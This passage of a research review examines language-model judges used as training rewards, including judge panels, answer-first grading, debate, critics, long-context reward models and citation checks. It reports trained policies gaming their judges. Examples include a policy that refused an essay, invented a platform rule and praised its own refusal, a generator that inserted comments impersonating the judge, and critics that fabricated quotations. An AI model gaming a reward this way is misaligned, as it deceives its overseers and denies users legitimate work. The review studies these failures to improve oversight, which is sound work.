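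| **Qwen3-14B** | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| **Panel of three** | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

A judge more than three times the policy's size still accepted 77% of the wrong answers. The panel accepted 55%, and the average over all three runs was 65%. The panel did barely better than its strictest member, which accepted 57%. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted about 47% (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92).

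Zhou explains this with a simple model in which each wrong answer has a plausibility s and judge i accepts it with probability qᵢ(s), which never falls as s rises. If the judges decide independently for any given s, the panel's false-positive rate is the average of q₁(s)q₂(s)q₃(s) over wrong answers. This is at least as large as the product of the three averages, because all three probabilities are high for the same answers. For example, if each judge accepts half of all wrong answers, the panel accepts one in eight when their decisions are fully independent, but half when plausibility alone determines them and all three accept the same answers.

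Majority voting has the same weakness, and so does any other rule under which an extra vote to accept can't turn acceptance into rejection. Training pushes the policy towards answers that every panel member finds plausible, and no such rule can reject an answer that all the members accept. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

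In mathematics, each judge could have worked out the answer and so, in principle, could have disagreed with the others. Judges who all lack the same document have less chance of correcting one another. A panel's verdict still depends only on the question, the options, the answer and the argument, so it can't beat the best score a single judge could give from them. A panel might help if its members had read different parts of the story, but the benefit would then come from the text.

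### Making the judge answer first

One change to the judge's procedure did work. When Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the proposed answer if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the model was the same and could still see the proposed answer.

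The judge could solve about 93% of these problems. Zhou attributes its earlier failures to anchoring, meaning that the judge's own solution was biased towards the proposed answer.

Zhou's guarantee applies to a judge that works this way. It accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, which can't happen more often than mistakes of any kind, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own solving accuracy

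where the solving accuracy is measured on the problems that the policy got wrong. Here the limit is about 0.07. The earlier rate of 0.719 is ten times as high, which shows that the judge had not been working independently. The new rate of 0.012 is well below the limit, probably because two solvers who both slip on an arithmetic problem seldom arrive at the same wrong number.

Zhou also trained a policy on the verdicts of a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The better reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

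Having a judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the task. In a programming experiment, Zhou took 16 programs for each problem and selected one that the judge accepted, if it accepted any. A judge with 8 billion parameters overstated the selected programs' success rate by 38 percentage points, but by only 23 when it wrote its own solution first. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, writing one first increased the overstatement from 59 points to 64.

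### The same limit when the story is hidden

On two-option questions about a story, the limit on the false-positive rate becomes an exact value, equal to the judge's error rate on the questions that the policy got wrong. There is only one wrong option, so if the judge and the policy are both wrong, they have chosen the same answer and the judge accepts it.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo answered 48% of the questions correctly without the story and 92.5% with it. If it were used as a judge that answers each question itself before grading, its false-positive rate would be 0.52 without the story and 0.075 with it.

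Nobody has measured these two rates. They are correct only if the judge chooses its answer before the policy's answer or argument can influence it, accepts only a policy answer that matches its own, and is as accurate on the questions the policy gets wrong as on the full set. The last assumption is doubtful, because a question that misleads the policy may well mislead the judge too, which would raise both rates. The accuracies also come from a small sample.

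When a question has four options, a judge that guesses evenly among them accepts 25% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. Its low false-positive rate can make it look strict, but its discrimination is zero.

Having the judge answer before it reads the policy's argument would still help somewhat when the judge can't read the story, because the policy would gain nothing by making its argument more persuasive. However, the judge would also ignore any verified quotes in the argument, which may be its only evidence about the story. If it reads those quotes before answering, the policy can again influence its choice by selecting what to quote. Zhou's remedy is effective mainly because the judge can find the answer alone, which it can't do for a question about a document unless it can read the document.

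### Does a better judge fail more slowly?

A more capable judge might at least delay the damage, either because the judge's own quality matters most or because its lead over the policy does. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested both explanations on the same kind of mathematics problems, using 12 pairings of policy and judge. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion. Each judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and replied yes or no without reasoning.

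In one case, a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41.

Wang measured each judge's initial quality as the probability that it scored a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Wang measured depth of exploitation on a scale where 0 means no change from the start of training and 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer. Better judges were exploited less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Larger judges also did better within each model family, but size was a poor guide across families. With the smaller policy, the depth was 0.37 for Qwen's 7-billion-parameter judge, 0.67 for Llama's 8-billion one and 0.85 for OLMo's 7-billion one.

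The results on speed are less clear. In one comparison that Wang specified in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its policy reached the halfway point 3.5 times sooner. That contradicts the view that a large lead protects a judge, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

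No pairing raised accuracy on held-out problems by more than four points. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with this reward, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judges.

All these judges saw the full problem, and their initial quality ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. If neither the judge nor the policy has seen the deciding evidence, the judge would start near 0.5 whatever its size. Wang's trend therefore gives no reason to expect a larger judge to stay reliable for long, although nobody has tested the trend with judges that start near 0.5.

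### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can also reason at length before it scores an answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without reasoning on general chat requests. They trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model that served as the standard of quality. They then trained policies against those judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

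Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking its reward. The scores from its training judge approached the maximum while those from the large model fell. With larger non-reasoning judges, the large model's scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the judge with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent the fall. Policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving according to the large model.

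A check on fixed examples would not have predicted the difference. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the large model slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the smaller reasoning judge produced the policy that the large model preferred.

When Liu and colleagues read that policy's outputs, they found that the model, which had only 8 billion parameters, had learned to deceive both judges. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, invented a platform rule against such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged a separate benchmark and preferred the policy's creative writing to a Gemini model's about 90% of the time.

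Better reasoning therefore changed the problem into one that the large model couldn't detect. Liu and colleagues had no reference answers for these requests, so only reading the outputs exposed the failure. Like an invented quotation, the invented rules support an output with a text that doesn't exist. A reasoning judge may notice that a quotation fits badly with the rest of an argument, but it can't work out what a story says from an argument that misreports the story.

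### Training debaters on a story the judge can't read

The previous results on debate mostly came from models without special training for it. Two studies on QuALITY trained the debaters themselves.

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used reinforcement learning to train models based on Claude 2. The debaters read the passage and wrote one argument for each of two answers, without seeing each other's arguments, and a program marked the verified quotes. The judge could not see the passage. Over 50 training steps, its accuracy on held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a naive judge stayed at about 67%. But Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on correct answers, and found no strong relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, so the gain may come mostly from the judge's training.

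In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed while training the debaters. The debaters were 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 with a context window extended to hold the stories. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates. Without that fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

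At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches, and the debate continued from both. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in the debater's side at the end. Training then shifted the debater towards the speech with the higher reward, without using the correct answers at any step.

The trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. On 433 hard questions, the judge was about four percentage points more accurate with trained debaters than with untrained ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Consultants trained in the same way became more persuasive, winning the judge over about 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

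Changes in the arguments suggest why. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely statistically significant. By the end of training, 98% of what a consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first. The word counts somewhat overstate the improvement in debate. In one published transcript, a fully trained debater gets stuck in a quotation and repeats "It's not big" dozens of times.

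Debaters who won more often with the training judge also won more often with an untrained GPT-4o judge (correlation 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was 0.51. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that consultants had learned tricks specific to the training judge, while debaters had learned more generally useful ways to argue.

This is the most direct evidence that training an opponent can help a judge who can't read the document. A large limitation for question answering is that the researchers assigned each debater its answer. They trained the models to argue for that answer, not to choose the correct one, so the four-point gain is in the judge's accuracy. The experiment doesn't show how accurate a policy would become if it chose its own answers and trained on the judge's verdicts.

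### Training a critic when the judge has the whole problem

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind did let the policy choose its own answer, but on competition mathematics. The same model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote a solution as the generator and attacked it as the critic. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. It read the problem, the solution and the critique, but had no reference answer and didn't see the generator's or the critic's private reasoning.

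The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remainder. In the comparison run, the judge saw the solution without any critique.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| **Judge alone** | 72.6% |
| **Judge with a critic** | 74.7% |
| **Answer key** | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Peak accuracy was only two points higher with the critic, but it then levelled off and stayed there. Without the critic, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to correctness. Avoiding this decline matters more than the two points, because a developer without reference answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

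Without an opponent, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote long critiques that won almost regardless of the solution's quality, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even with this limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and complained about ambiguities in the problem's wording. In their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers accept that a critic may lie, since a developer would deploy only the generator's first answer. They are less comfortable with the word limit, which may also stop the critic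 from explaining a subtle mistake.

### How much of this carries over to hidden documents?

The judge in the DeepMind experiment could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. It could also see the solution and check whether a step the critic attacked was wrong, whereas a judge without the story can check only the quotations.

The researchers came closest to such a judge when they turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could seldom solve a problem. The critic then often invented quotations, and the judge accepted them even though it had the problem and the solution to check them against. Letting the generator reply to the critique made the verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a single critique. This extra round had not helped the normal judge. A developer whose judge lacks the document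 might therefore also need rebuttals, and would certainly need a program to check the quotations.

New evidence from Elasky and colleagues suggests that a critic can partly make up for a weaker judge. They varied the judge's size and instructions, again with the whole task visible to the judge. Verdict quality hardly changed in debate but depended on both factors in consultancy. Some of debate's apparent advantage came from consultancy's poor result under the original conditions, but debate kept a clear advantage with a larger judge and simpler instructions. The critic and judge shared a base model in these tests, so a much stronger critic might change the results.

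When the judge can't see the document, an informed critic is more promising than a larger judge or a panel, because it can add passages that the policy left out. Nobody appears to have combined the two lines of evidence by training a policy that chooses its own answers, using rewards from a judge that sees only what the policy and a critic quote. That experiment would also need questions that no short quotation can settle.

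One attempt to train debaters on QuALITY failed even though the model that assessed the claims had the passage (Guan and Hou, 2026, *When Debate Fails*). In the protocol, a prover model breaks a claim about the answer into smaller claims, and an estimator model gives each a probability of being true. The prover then pursues the claim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, until a stronger model checks the last one.

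Neither model learned much. The prover's behaviour barely changed from where it started, and it often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the original one. In a published transcript, the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though the passage was in its prompt. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds, so this is weak evidence against the protocol. But the experiment does show that a model can have the whole passage in its input and still fail to judge a claim about it.

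## Is it enough to give the judge the full document?

A judge that has the whole document may overlook the deciding evidence, or may prefer the worse answer for a reason unrelated to the text. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when Khan and colleagues gave it the whole story, but judges have done much worse on longer texts and when comparing written answers. A developer can give the judge much less to read by supplying retrieved passages, cited sources or a reference answer instead, but each of these has a different weakness.

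### Judging answers about longer texts

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, a test of judges on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Its questions, texts and reference answers come from existing datasets for seven kinds of task, including question answering, summarizing and coding. Several language models wrote responses, and an automatic metric scored each one against the reference to decide which was better. The judge receives the question, the full text and the responses. In 1,000 of the 1,900 items, it picks the better of two responses, and in the rest it ranks two, three or four.

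Tang and colleagues produced some of the worse answers for their question-answering pairs by deleting the documents containing the clue before a model answered. The judge then has to recognize when an answer came from a model that, much like the policy trained on truncated stories, lacked the evidence.

In a first trial with four judges, the best judge was nearly perfect on texts under 1,000 tokens, but all four fell below 50% at 4,000 tokens. The full results are less uniform. The table shows accuracy on pairs, where random guessing would score 50%.

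| Judge | 4K tokens | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 57.9% | 49.0% | 56.5% | 80.9% |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 61.4% | 57.1% | 64.2% | 80.8% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 74.9% | 59.7% | 32.8% | 36.5% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 53.9% | 48.2% | 23.4% | 25.2% |
| **Qwen3-8B after training** | 60.3% | 51.8% | 53.3% | 87.0% |

Llama got worse as the texts grew, but Gemini and the larger Qwen model did best on the longest ones. The table can't isolate the effect of length, because the mix of tasks also changes with length. Safety questions make up about a quarter of the shortest group and none of the longest.

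Scores far below 50% suggest a problem other than poor reading. Tang and colleagues found that judges often ignored the required output format when the input was long, so a program could not read their verdicts. Other judges wrote an explanation that favored one response and then chose the other. In training, a program that reads only the verdict would then reward the wrong answer, even though the judge had reasoned correctly.

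To train better judges, Tang and colleagues first found the parts of each text that mattered for the verdict. They gave a strong model only those parts and collected its judgments. They then trained a smaller model to reach the same judgments from the full text. A second stage of training favored verdicts that agreed with their explanations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took at most 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

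After training, Qwen3-8B matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on the average over all tasks, but the gains were uneven. QuALITY's passages are mostly between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens long, and at 8,000 tokens none of the four trained judges scored above 55.4%. On the question-answering pairs, which cover all lengths, the four trained judges scored between 52.1% and 62.5%, compared with 65.4% for Gemini. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key, since an automatic metric can misjudge which of two answers is better.

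Tang and colleagues also used one of their judges to select training data. A policy wrote two answers to each of 4,000 prompts, the judge picked one, and the policy trained on the picks. The policy improved on a separate set of long-text tasks, whereas reward models built for short texts gave no useful guidance. There was only one round of selection, so the policy had little chance to learn the judge's weaknesses.

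### Which answer should the judge prefer?

When two written answers differ in several ways, the judge also needs to know which differences matter most. For ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, set out an order of criteria:

1. **Refusal:** if the text doesn't contain the answer, declining to answer beats answering. If it does, answering beats declining.
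2. **Faithfulness:** between two substantive answers, the one whose claims the text supports wins.
3. **Completeness:** between two equally faithful answers, the more thorough one wins.
4. **Conciseness:** between two equally complete answers, the one without extra material wins.

In one pair, both answers say that the Minnesota Timberwolves had the first pick in the 2015 NBA draft. One adds that the Los Angeles Lakers held the first pick for 2018, which the text doesn't support, so it loses on faithfulness.

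Each judge sees every pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and must choose correctly both times, so guessing would score 25%. The best judge, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%, followed by o3-mini at 52.6% and DeepSeek-R1 at 51.9%. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well do better. The texts average only about 1,000 tokens, so length can't explain most of the errors, although accuracy did fall as texts grew longer.

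Accuracy varied widely between criteria. On faithfulness in question answering, o1 scored 84.4%. It scored 96.0% when the right choice was to answer, but 48.4% when the right choice was to decline. If a policy lacks the deciding evidence, a judge with this bias will often reward a guess over an honest refusal. On conciseness in question answering, o1 scored 15.3%, which is worse than chance. Judges tended to prefer longer answers, and in these pairs the wordier answers averaged 281 tokens, while the better ones averaged 116.

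Many judges also changed their choice when the answers swapped places. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read six judges' explanations to check whether their correct verdicts rested on the right criterion. When only verdicts that passed this check counted as correct, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average, mostly on completeness and conciseness. Telling judges exactly which criterion to apply helped only a little, and a panel of three judges rarely beat its best member.

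The results on refusal and faithfulness matter most for rewarding correct answers. A developer who needs only a right-or-wrong verdict can avoid some of the other biases by having the judge score one short answer at a time, without the argument.

### Training a judge to use the text

Ordinary preference data does little to teach a reward model to use a document. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) therefore built 4,000 training pairs in which the better answer depends on the retrieved text. They took web-search questions, had several models answer them from the accompanying documents, and had DeepSeek-V3 label the answers. They then paired a preferred answer that was relevant and factually supported with a rejected one that was irrelevant or unsupported. In a tenth of the pairs, the documents lacked a passage needed for the answer, and the preferred response said so.

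They trained reward models with between 7 and 24 billion parameters. Each model scores answers separately, so the order of the answers has no effect and guessing would score 50%. The table compares the largest of these models with Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on 80,000 general preferences. The overall scores also include summarization tasks.

| What the pair tests | Skywork | RAGferee |
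|---|---|---|
| **Answering when the text has the answer** | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| **Declining when it doesn't** | 23.2% | 81.6% |
| **Faithfulness, question answering** | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| **Completeness, question answering** | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| **Conciseness, question answering** | 43.5% | 76.5% |
| **Overall** | 59.7% | 75.2% |

The largest gain was in declining to answer. To test whether the text caused the improvement, Coman and colleagues trained the same models without it, and the models' overall scores fell to between 52% and 57%. The drop is large enough to take seriously, although they also stopped using factual support to choose the pairs, which could explain part of it.

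On a second benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, which also supplies retrieved text, the general reward models unexpectedly beat the specialized ones. When Coman and colleagues removed the text from the judges' input, the general models lost only about four points and the specialized ones improved. Most of the pairs could apparently be judged from the answers alone, so a high score on that benchmark is poor evidence that a reward model uses the retrieved text.

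Targeted training can also improve a judge less than training on other data. For *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) made 1,220 pairs from 100 expert questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with ten passages, which either included the one that settled it or left out every passage on that topic. Training the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model on these pairs raised its accuracy on their legal test from 59.3% to 61.9%, while training it on ContextualJudgeBench, which contains no legal pairs of this kind, raised it to 67.6%.

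The difficulty came from the lengths of the answers. A refusal is usually much shorter than an unsupported answer, so a model can do well on such pairs by learning to use length instead of evidence. When Franzone and colleagues rewrote answers to make their lengths similar and trained on both sets, accuracy reached 84.9%.

On yes-or-no questions about American housing law, the untrained model also preferred "Yes" almost every time, so it was right on all the questions whose answer was "Yes" and 0.3% of those whose answer was "No". After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "Yes" questions and 74.2% of the "No" questions, although the training data came mainly from Victorian criminal law.

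Franzone and colleagues also tested 14 open models from several developers on ContextualJudgeBench and found them barely better than guessing before any special training. They scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to its wording, which favors short answers, so asking the same models for a verdict might have given better results. Like Coman and colleagues, they showed that a small judge can learn to consult a text. Neither group trained a policy against its reward models, so their studies don't show whether a judge would keep consulting the text as a policy learns to raise its score.

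### When retrieval misses the evidence

A developer can give the judge only the passages that a search program finds most relevant to the question. This shortens the input, but the judge then depends on the search to find the right passages.

An experiment on answering questions shows how costly a missed passage can be. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LAZYMEM*, studied assistants that must recall facts from long conversation histories. They gave a model the messages needed for 40 questions, then removed or added some:

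| Messages supplied | Accuracy | Average input |
|---|---|---|
| **All the needed ones** | 77.5% | 728 tokens |
| **One needed message missing** | 18.0% | 603 tokens |
| **All needed, plus five others** | 79.2% | 2,021 tokens |
| **All needed, plus all the other local messages** | 42.5% | 30,385 tokens |

Adding a few irrelevant messages did no measurable harm, but leaving out one needed message made most answers wrong. In the last row, the model had all the evidence it needed but still failed when that evidence lay among 30,000 tokens of other conversation. A search that returns somewhat too much is therefore safer than one that returns too little, and it can also work better than supplying the whole conversation.

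These figures are for a model answering questions, but a judge given the same passages would miss the same information. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the correct answer was a fault in a phone's navigation. The search missed it and returned a similar incident involving a self-checkout machine, which the model gave as its answer. A judge that relied on the same search would see good support for the wrong answer. It might do better with a separate search based on both the question and the proposed answer.

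Shortening passages carries a similar risk. To answer a question about a house purchase, a model needed both the approved loan of $350,000 and the sale price of $325,000, but the compressed notes kept only the loan. Many of QuALITY's hard questions also draw on several paragraphs, so a judge given one relevant passage could still lack the evidence needed to answer correctly.

### Checking a cited source

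If the policy cites a source for each claim, the judge can check one claim against one source at a time. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on this task. They used a long report on 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping, and altered about 60% of its claims. The judge received a claim and the content of the cited web page, then decided in separate calls whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For example, a page on calculus is relevant to the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, but contradicts it.

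Judges rejected between about 86% and nearly 100% of altered claims, depending on the type of alteration. They more often erred by rejecting good citations. On factual support, they rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the cited page supported. Leung and colleagues warn that a policy trained on such verdicts might learn to hedge or to cite less.

They also show why a single accuracy score is a poor guide to choosing a judge. On factual support, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini had similar F1 scores (0.649 and 0.671), which account for both missed and wrongly accepted cases. But their published error rates imply that GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 53% of supported claims and 2% of unsupported ones, a discrimination of 0.51, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 82% and 14%, a discrimination of 0.68. If supported and unsupported claims were equally common, then by the covariance formula, a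 model would learn more from one round of training with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge.

The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy. The judges' ranking could change on other material, because Leung and colleagues used a single report and deliberately made supported claims rare.

Even a perfect citation check covers only the cited source. In the story about the Belphins, the trained policy quoted a genuine line to support the wrong answer. A judge that saw only the passage around that line could have approved the citation without seeing the evidence elsewhere in the story that the Belphins were robots. For a long document, a citation check tests whether each claim has some support, but a correct answer needs the best support in the whole text.

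### When the judge disagrees with the reference answer

A judge with a reference answer doesn't need to read the document. It only has to decide whether two short answers mean the same thing. Some judges make mistakes even on this task, which should be easy, because they rely on what they learned in training over the reference answer.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and asked 13 language models to grade answers against them. For one question, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with either a plausible alternative, the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann, or a random one, Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A judge following its instructions should accept an answer that matches the replacement and reject "Buffon".

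When the reference answers to a set of science questions were replaced at random, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the answers it judged matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Rejecting matching answers was the most common error. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own answer, which suggests that judges could do the task but used their own answer instead of the reference.

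Newer models and reasoning models did much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. On the science questions, Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but a version trained to reason before answering fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. Lee and colleagues found that larger models within a family were not reliably less affected, and that telling ordinary models to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

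A judge should have few beliefs that conflict with the reference when a story is unfamiliar. Conflicts are more likely when a story contradicts the real world, as science fiction often does, or when the judge misremembers a famous novel.

Reference answers cause grading errors even without such conflicts, because a correct answer can be worded differently or the reference can be wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded answers on two conversation benchmarks using only the question and reference, and Yu and colleagues had three experts check every verdict. On one benchmark, the model made 34 errors, split almost evenly between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. On the other, it made 294 errors in 3,768 verdicts, and 293 of them were rejections of right answers. The experts also found mistakes in the reference answers to 19 of that benchmark's 314 questions.

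### What judges see in two current training runs

LazyMem and MEMENTO, both from 2026, use language models as judges while training a policy to work with very long texts, but they show the judge quite different things.

LazyMem's policy doesn't answer questions itself. It reads a stretch of conversation, decides which messages to keep for a given question, and rewrites those in shorter form for another model to use. The judge, Qwen3-32B, sees the original message, the shortened version, the question, the correct answer and a chain of reasoning that leads to it. It gives the shortened version 0, 1 or 2 points for faithfulness to the original (f) and the same for usefulness in answering (u). The quality score is

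(f + u) / 4 if f is above 0, and 0 otherwise

so a useful invention earns nothing.

This judge can check everything it has to score, because the relevant source is a single message. On 100 examples from training, its scores matched those of human experts 91% of the time for faithfulness and 85% for usefulness. It can't penalize the policy for discarding an important message, because it scores only what the policy kept. A separate reward accounts for discarded messages, using the dataset's labels of which messages are needed.

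In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built a policy that answers questions about whole books, the longest with 2.5 million tokens. The policy is based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and has search tools and a context window of at most 20,000 tokens. The judge is given a reference answer of a few words or a short sentence instead of the book. It compares the policy's final answer with this reference, using a grading prompt from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

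A reference answer did not prevent reward hacking, which Zhang and colleagues report was frequent in early experiments. They responded by using fixed rules and a second call to a language model to screen every answer for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length. An answer that fails the screen gets no reward of any kind. In one run, they tightened the length limit in response to further hacking. They don't describe individual cases, but the screening criteria suggest some of the methods. For example, an answer that names several candidates may include the correct one, and a lenient judge may accept it.

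They also measured final accuracy with a different and much larger judge, so that tricks specific to the training judge would be less likely to inflate the result. Accuracy rose from 36.9% to 67.8%, so hacking can't account for most of the gain. The judge's scores don't show whether the policy found an answer in the book or recalled it from training. Recall is unlikely to explain the whole result, since accuracy was 64.9% on a benchmark where over 30% of the books are not public.

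Cost helps explain why the judge doesn't get the book. When Zhang and colleagues put whole books into the input of GLM-5.3, a 753-billion-parameter model, answering 4,708 questions cost $1,270, or about 27 cents each. MEMENTO's training settings imply roughly 900,000 scored answers, so having such a model read the book for every verdict would cost about $245,000 at that rate. A smaller judge would be cheaper, and so would storing the processed book and reusing it for all 16 answers that the policy writes to each question. The expense is much easier to justify for a QuALITY story, which is a small fraction of the length of most of these books.

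### Forms of access compared

The table includes verified quotes and debate, which earlier experiments tested with judges who could not read the story. The costs cover judging but not any training.

| What the judge gets | What it can check | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One argument with verified quotes** | Whether the quoted words are in the text | A word search and a short input | The policy leaves out passages that contradict its answer |
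| **Opposing arguments with verified quotes** | Which answer has the better quoted support | A second model that reads the text | The honest side misses evidence, or no short quote settles the question |
| **Retrieved passages** | Whether those passages support the answer | A search and a moderate input | The search misses a needed passage |
| **A cited source** | Whether one source supports one claim | One or two calls per claim | The judge rejects supported claims, or contrary evidence lies elsewhere |
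| **A reference answer** | Whether the answer matches the key | Very little per answer, once someone has written the key | The judge rejects correct answers in other words, overrules the key or accepts hedging |
| **A source passage and a reference answer** | Whether an output is faithful to the passage and useful | A short input, plus labeled data | The judge can't see what the policy left out |
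| **The full text** | In principle, any claim about the text | The whole text for each verdict, unless the developer reuses stored processing | The judge overlooks evidence, or prefers a long or confident answer to a better one |

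## What must the policy see, and what must it be rewarded for?

A reference answer lets a judge score answers without reading the document, but the score doesn't show the policy which paragraphs it should have used. If the policy has the whole document but rarely finds the right paragraphs, it may learn little even when the reference answers are perfect.

Finding evidence seems harder than reasoning from it. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts. The model scored 45% with the full text and 63% with quotations selected by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had access to the correct answers, so its selection may have given some of them away. But accuracy also rose, by up to 11 points, when the model extracted several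 sets of quotations itself and a judge picked the best. Picking the best of several chains of reasoning from the same quotations didn't help, because nearly all reached the same conclusion in the same way.

### Why the signal for finding evidence vanishes

Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, analyse this problem and propose an extra reward for finding the right passages. They cut each document into 64 numbered chunks. The policy first lists the chunks it considers relevant, Z, and then writes its answer, y. For a document X and a question Q, the probability of an output is

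π(y, Z | X, Q) = π(Z | X, Q) × π(y | X, Q, Z)

The first factor covers finding the evidence and the second covers answering. One model does both.

Let G be the set of needed chunks and pⱼ the probability that the policy lists chunk j. Chen and colleagues assume that the expected answer reward depends only on which needed chunks are in the list. The gradient, or push, towards listing chunk j is then the covariance between the answer reward and listing that chunk. It is at most

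pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) × δⱼ × P(Eⱼ)

where δⱼ is the most that chunk j can add to the reward, and Eⱼ is the event that the list already contains the other chunks that make it useful. If a question needs several chunks from a long document, Eⱼ seldom happens early in training, and the push almost disappears.

Suppose the policy lists each needed chunk with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and gets a reward of 1 only if it lists them all. With g needed chunks, the gradient towards listing each one is 0.2^g × 0.8. An evidence reward of 0.25 for every needed chunk the policy lists, whatever else it lists, adds 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 to that gradient.

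| Needed chunks | Chance of listing all | Chance that at least one of eight attempts does | Push from answer reward | Push from evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20% | 83% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| **2** | 4% | 28% | 0.032 | 0.04 |
| **3** | 0.8% | 6% | 0.0064 | 0.04 |
| **4** | 0.16% | 1.3% | 0.0013 | 0.04 |

The third column matters because Chen and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question (eight here) and compares each score with the group's average. When a question needs four chunks, all eight responses fail about 99% of the time. They then get the same score, so the policy learns nothing from the question.

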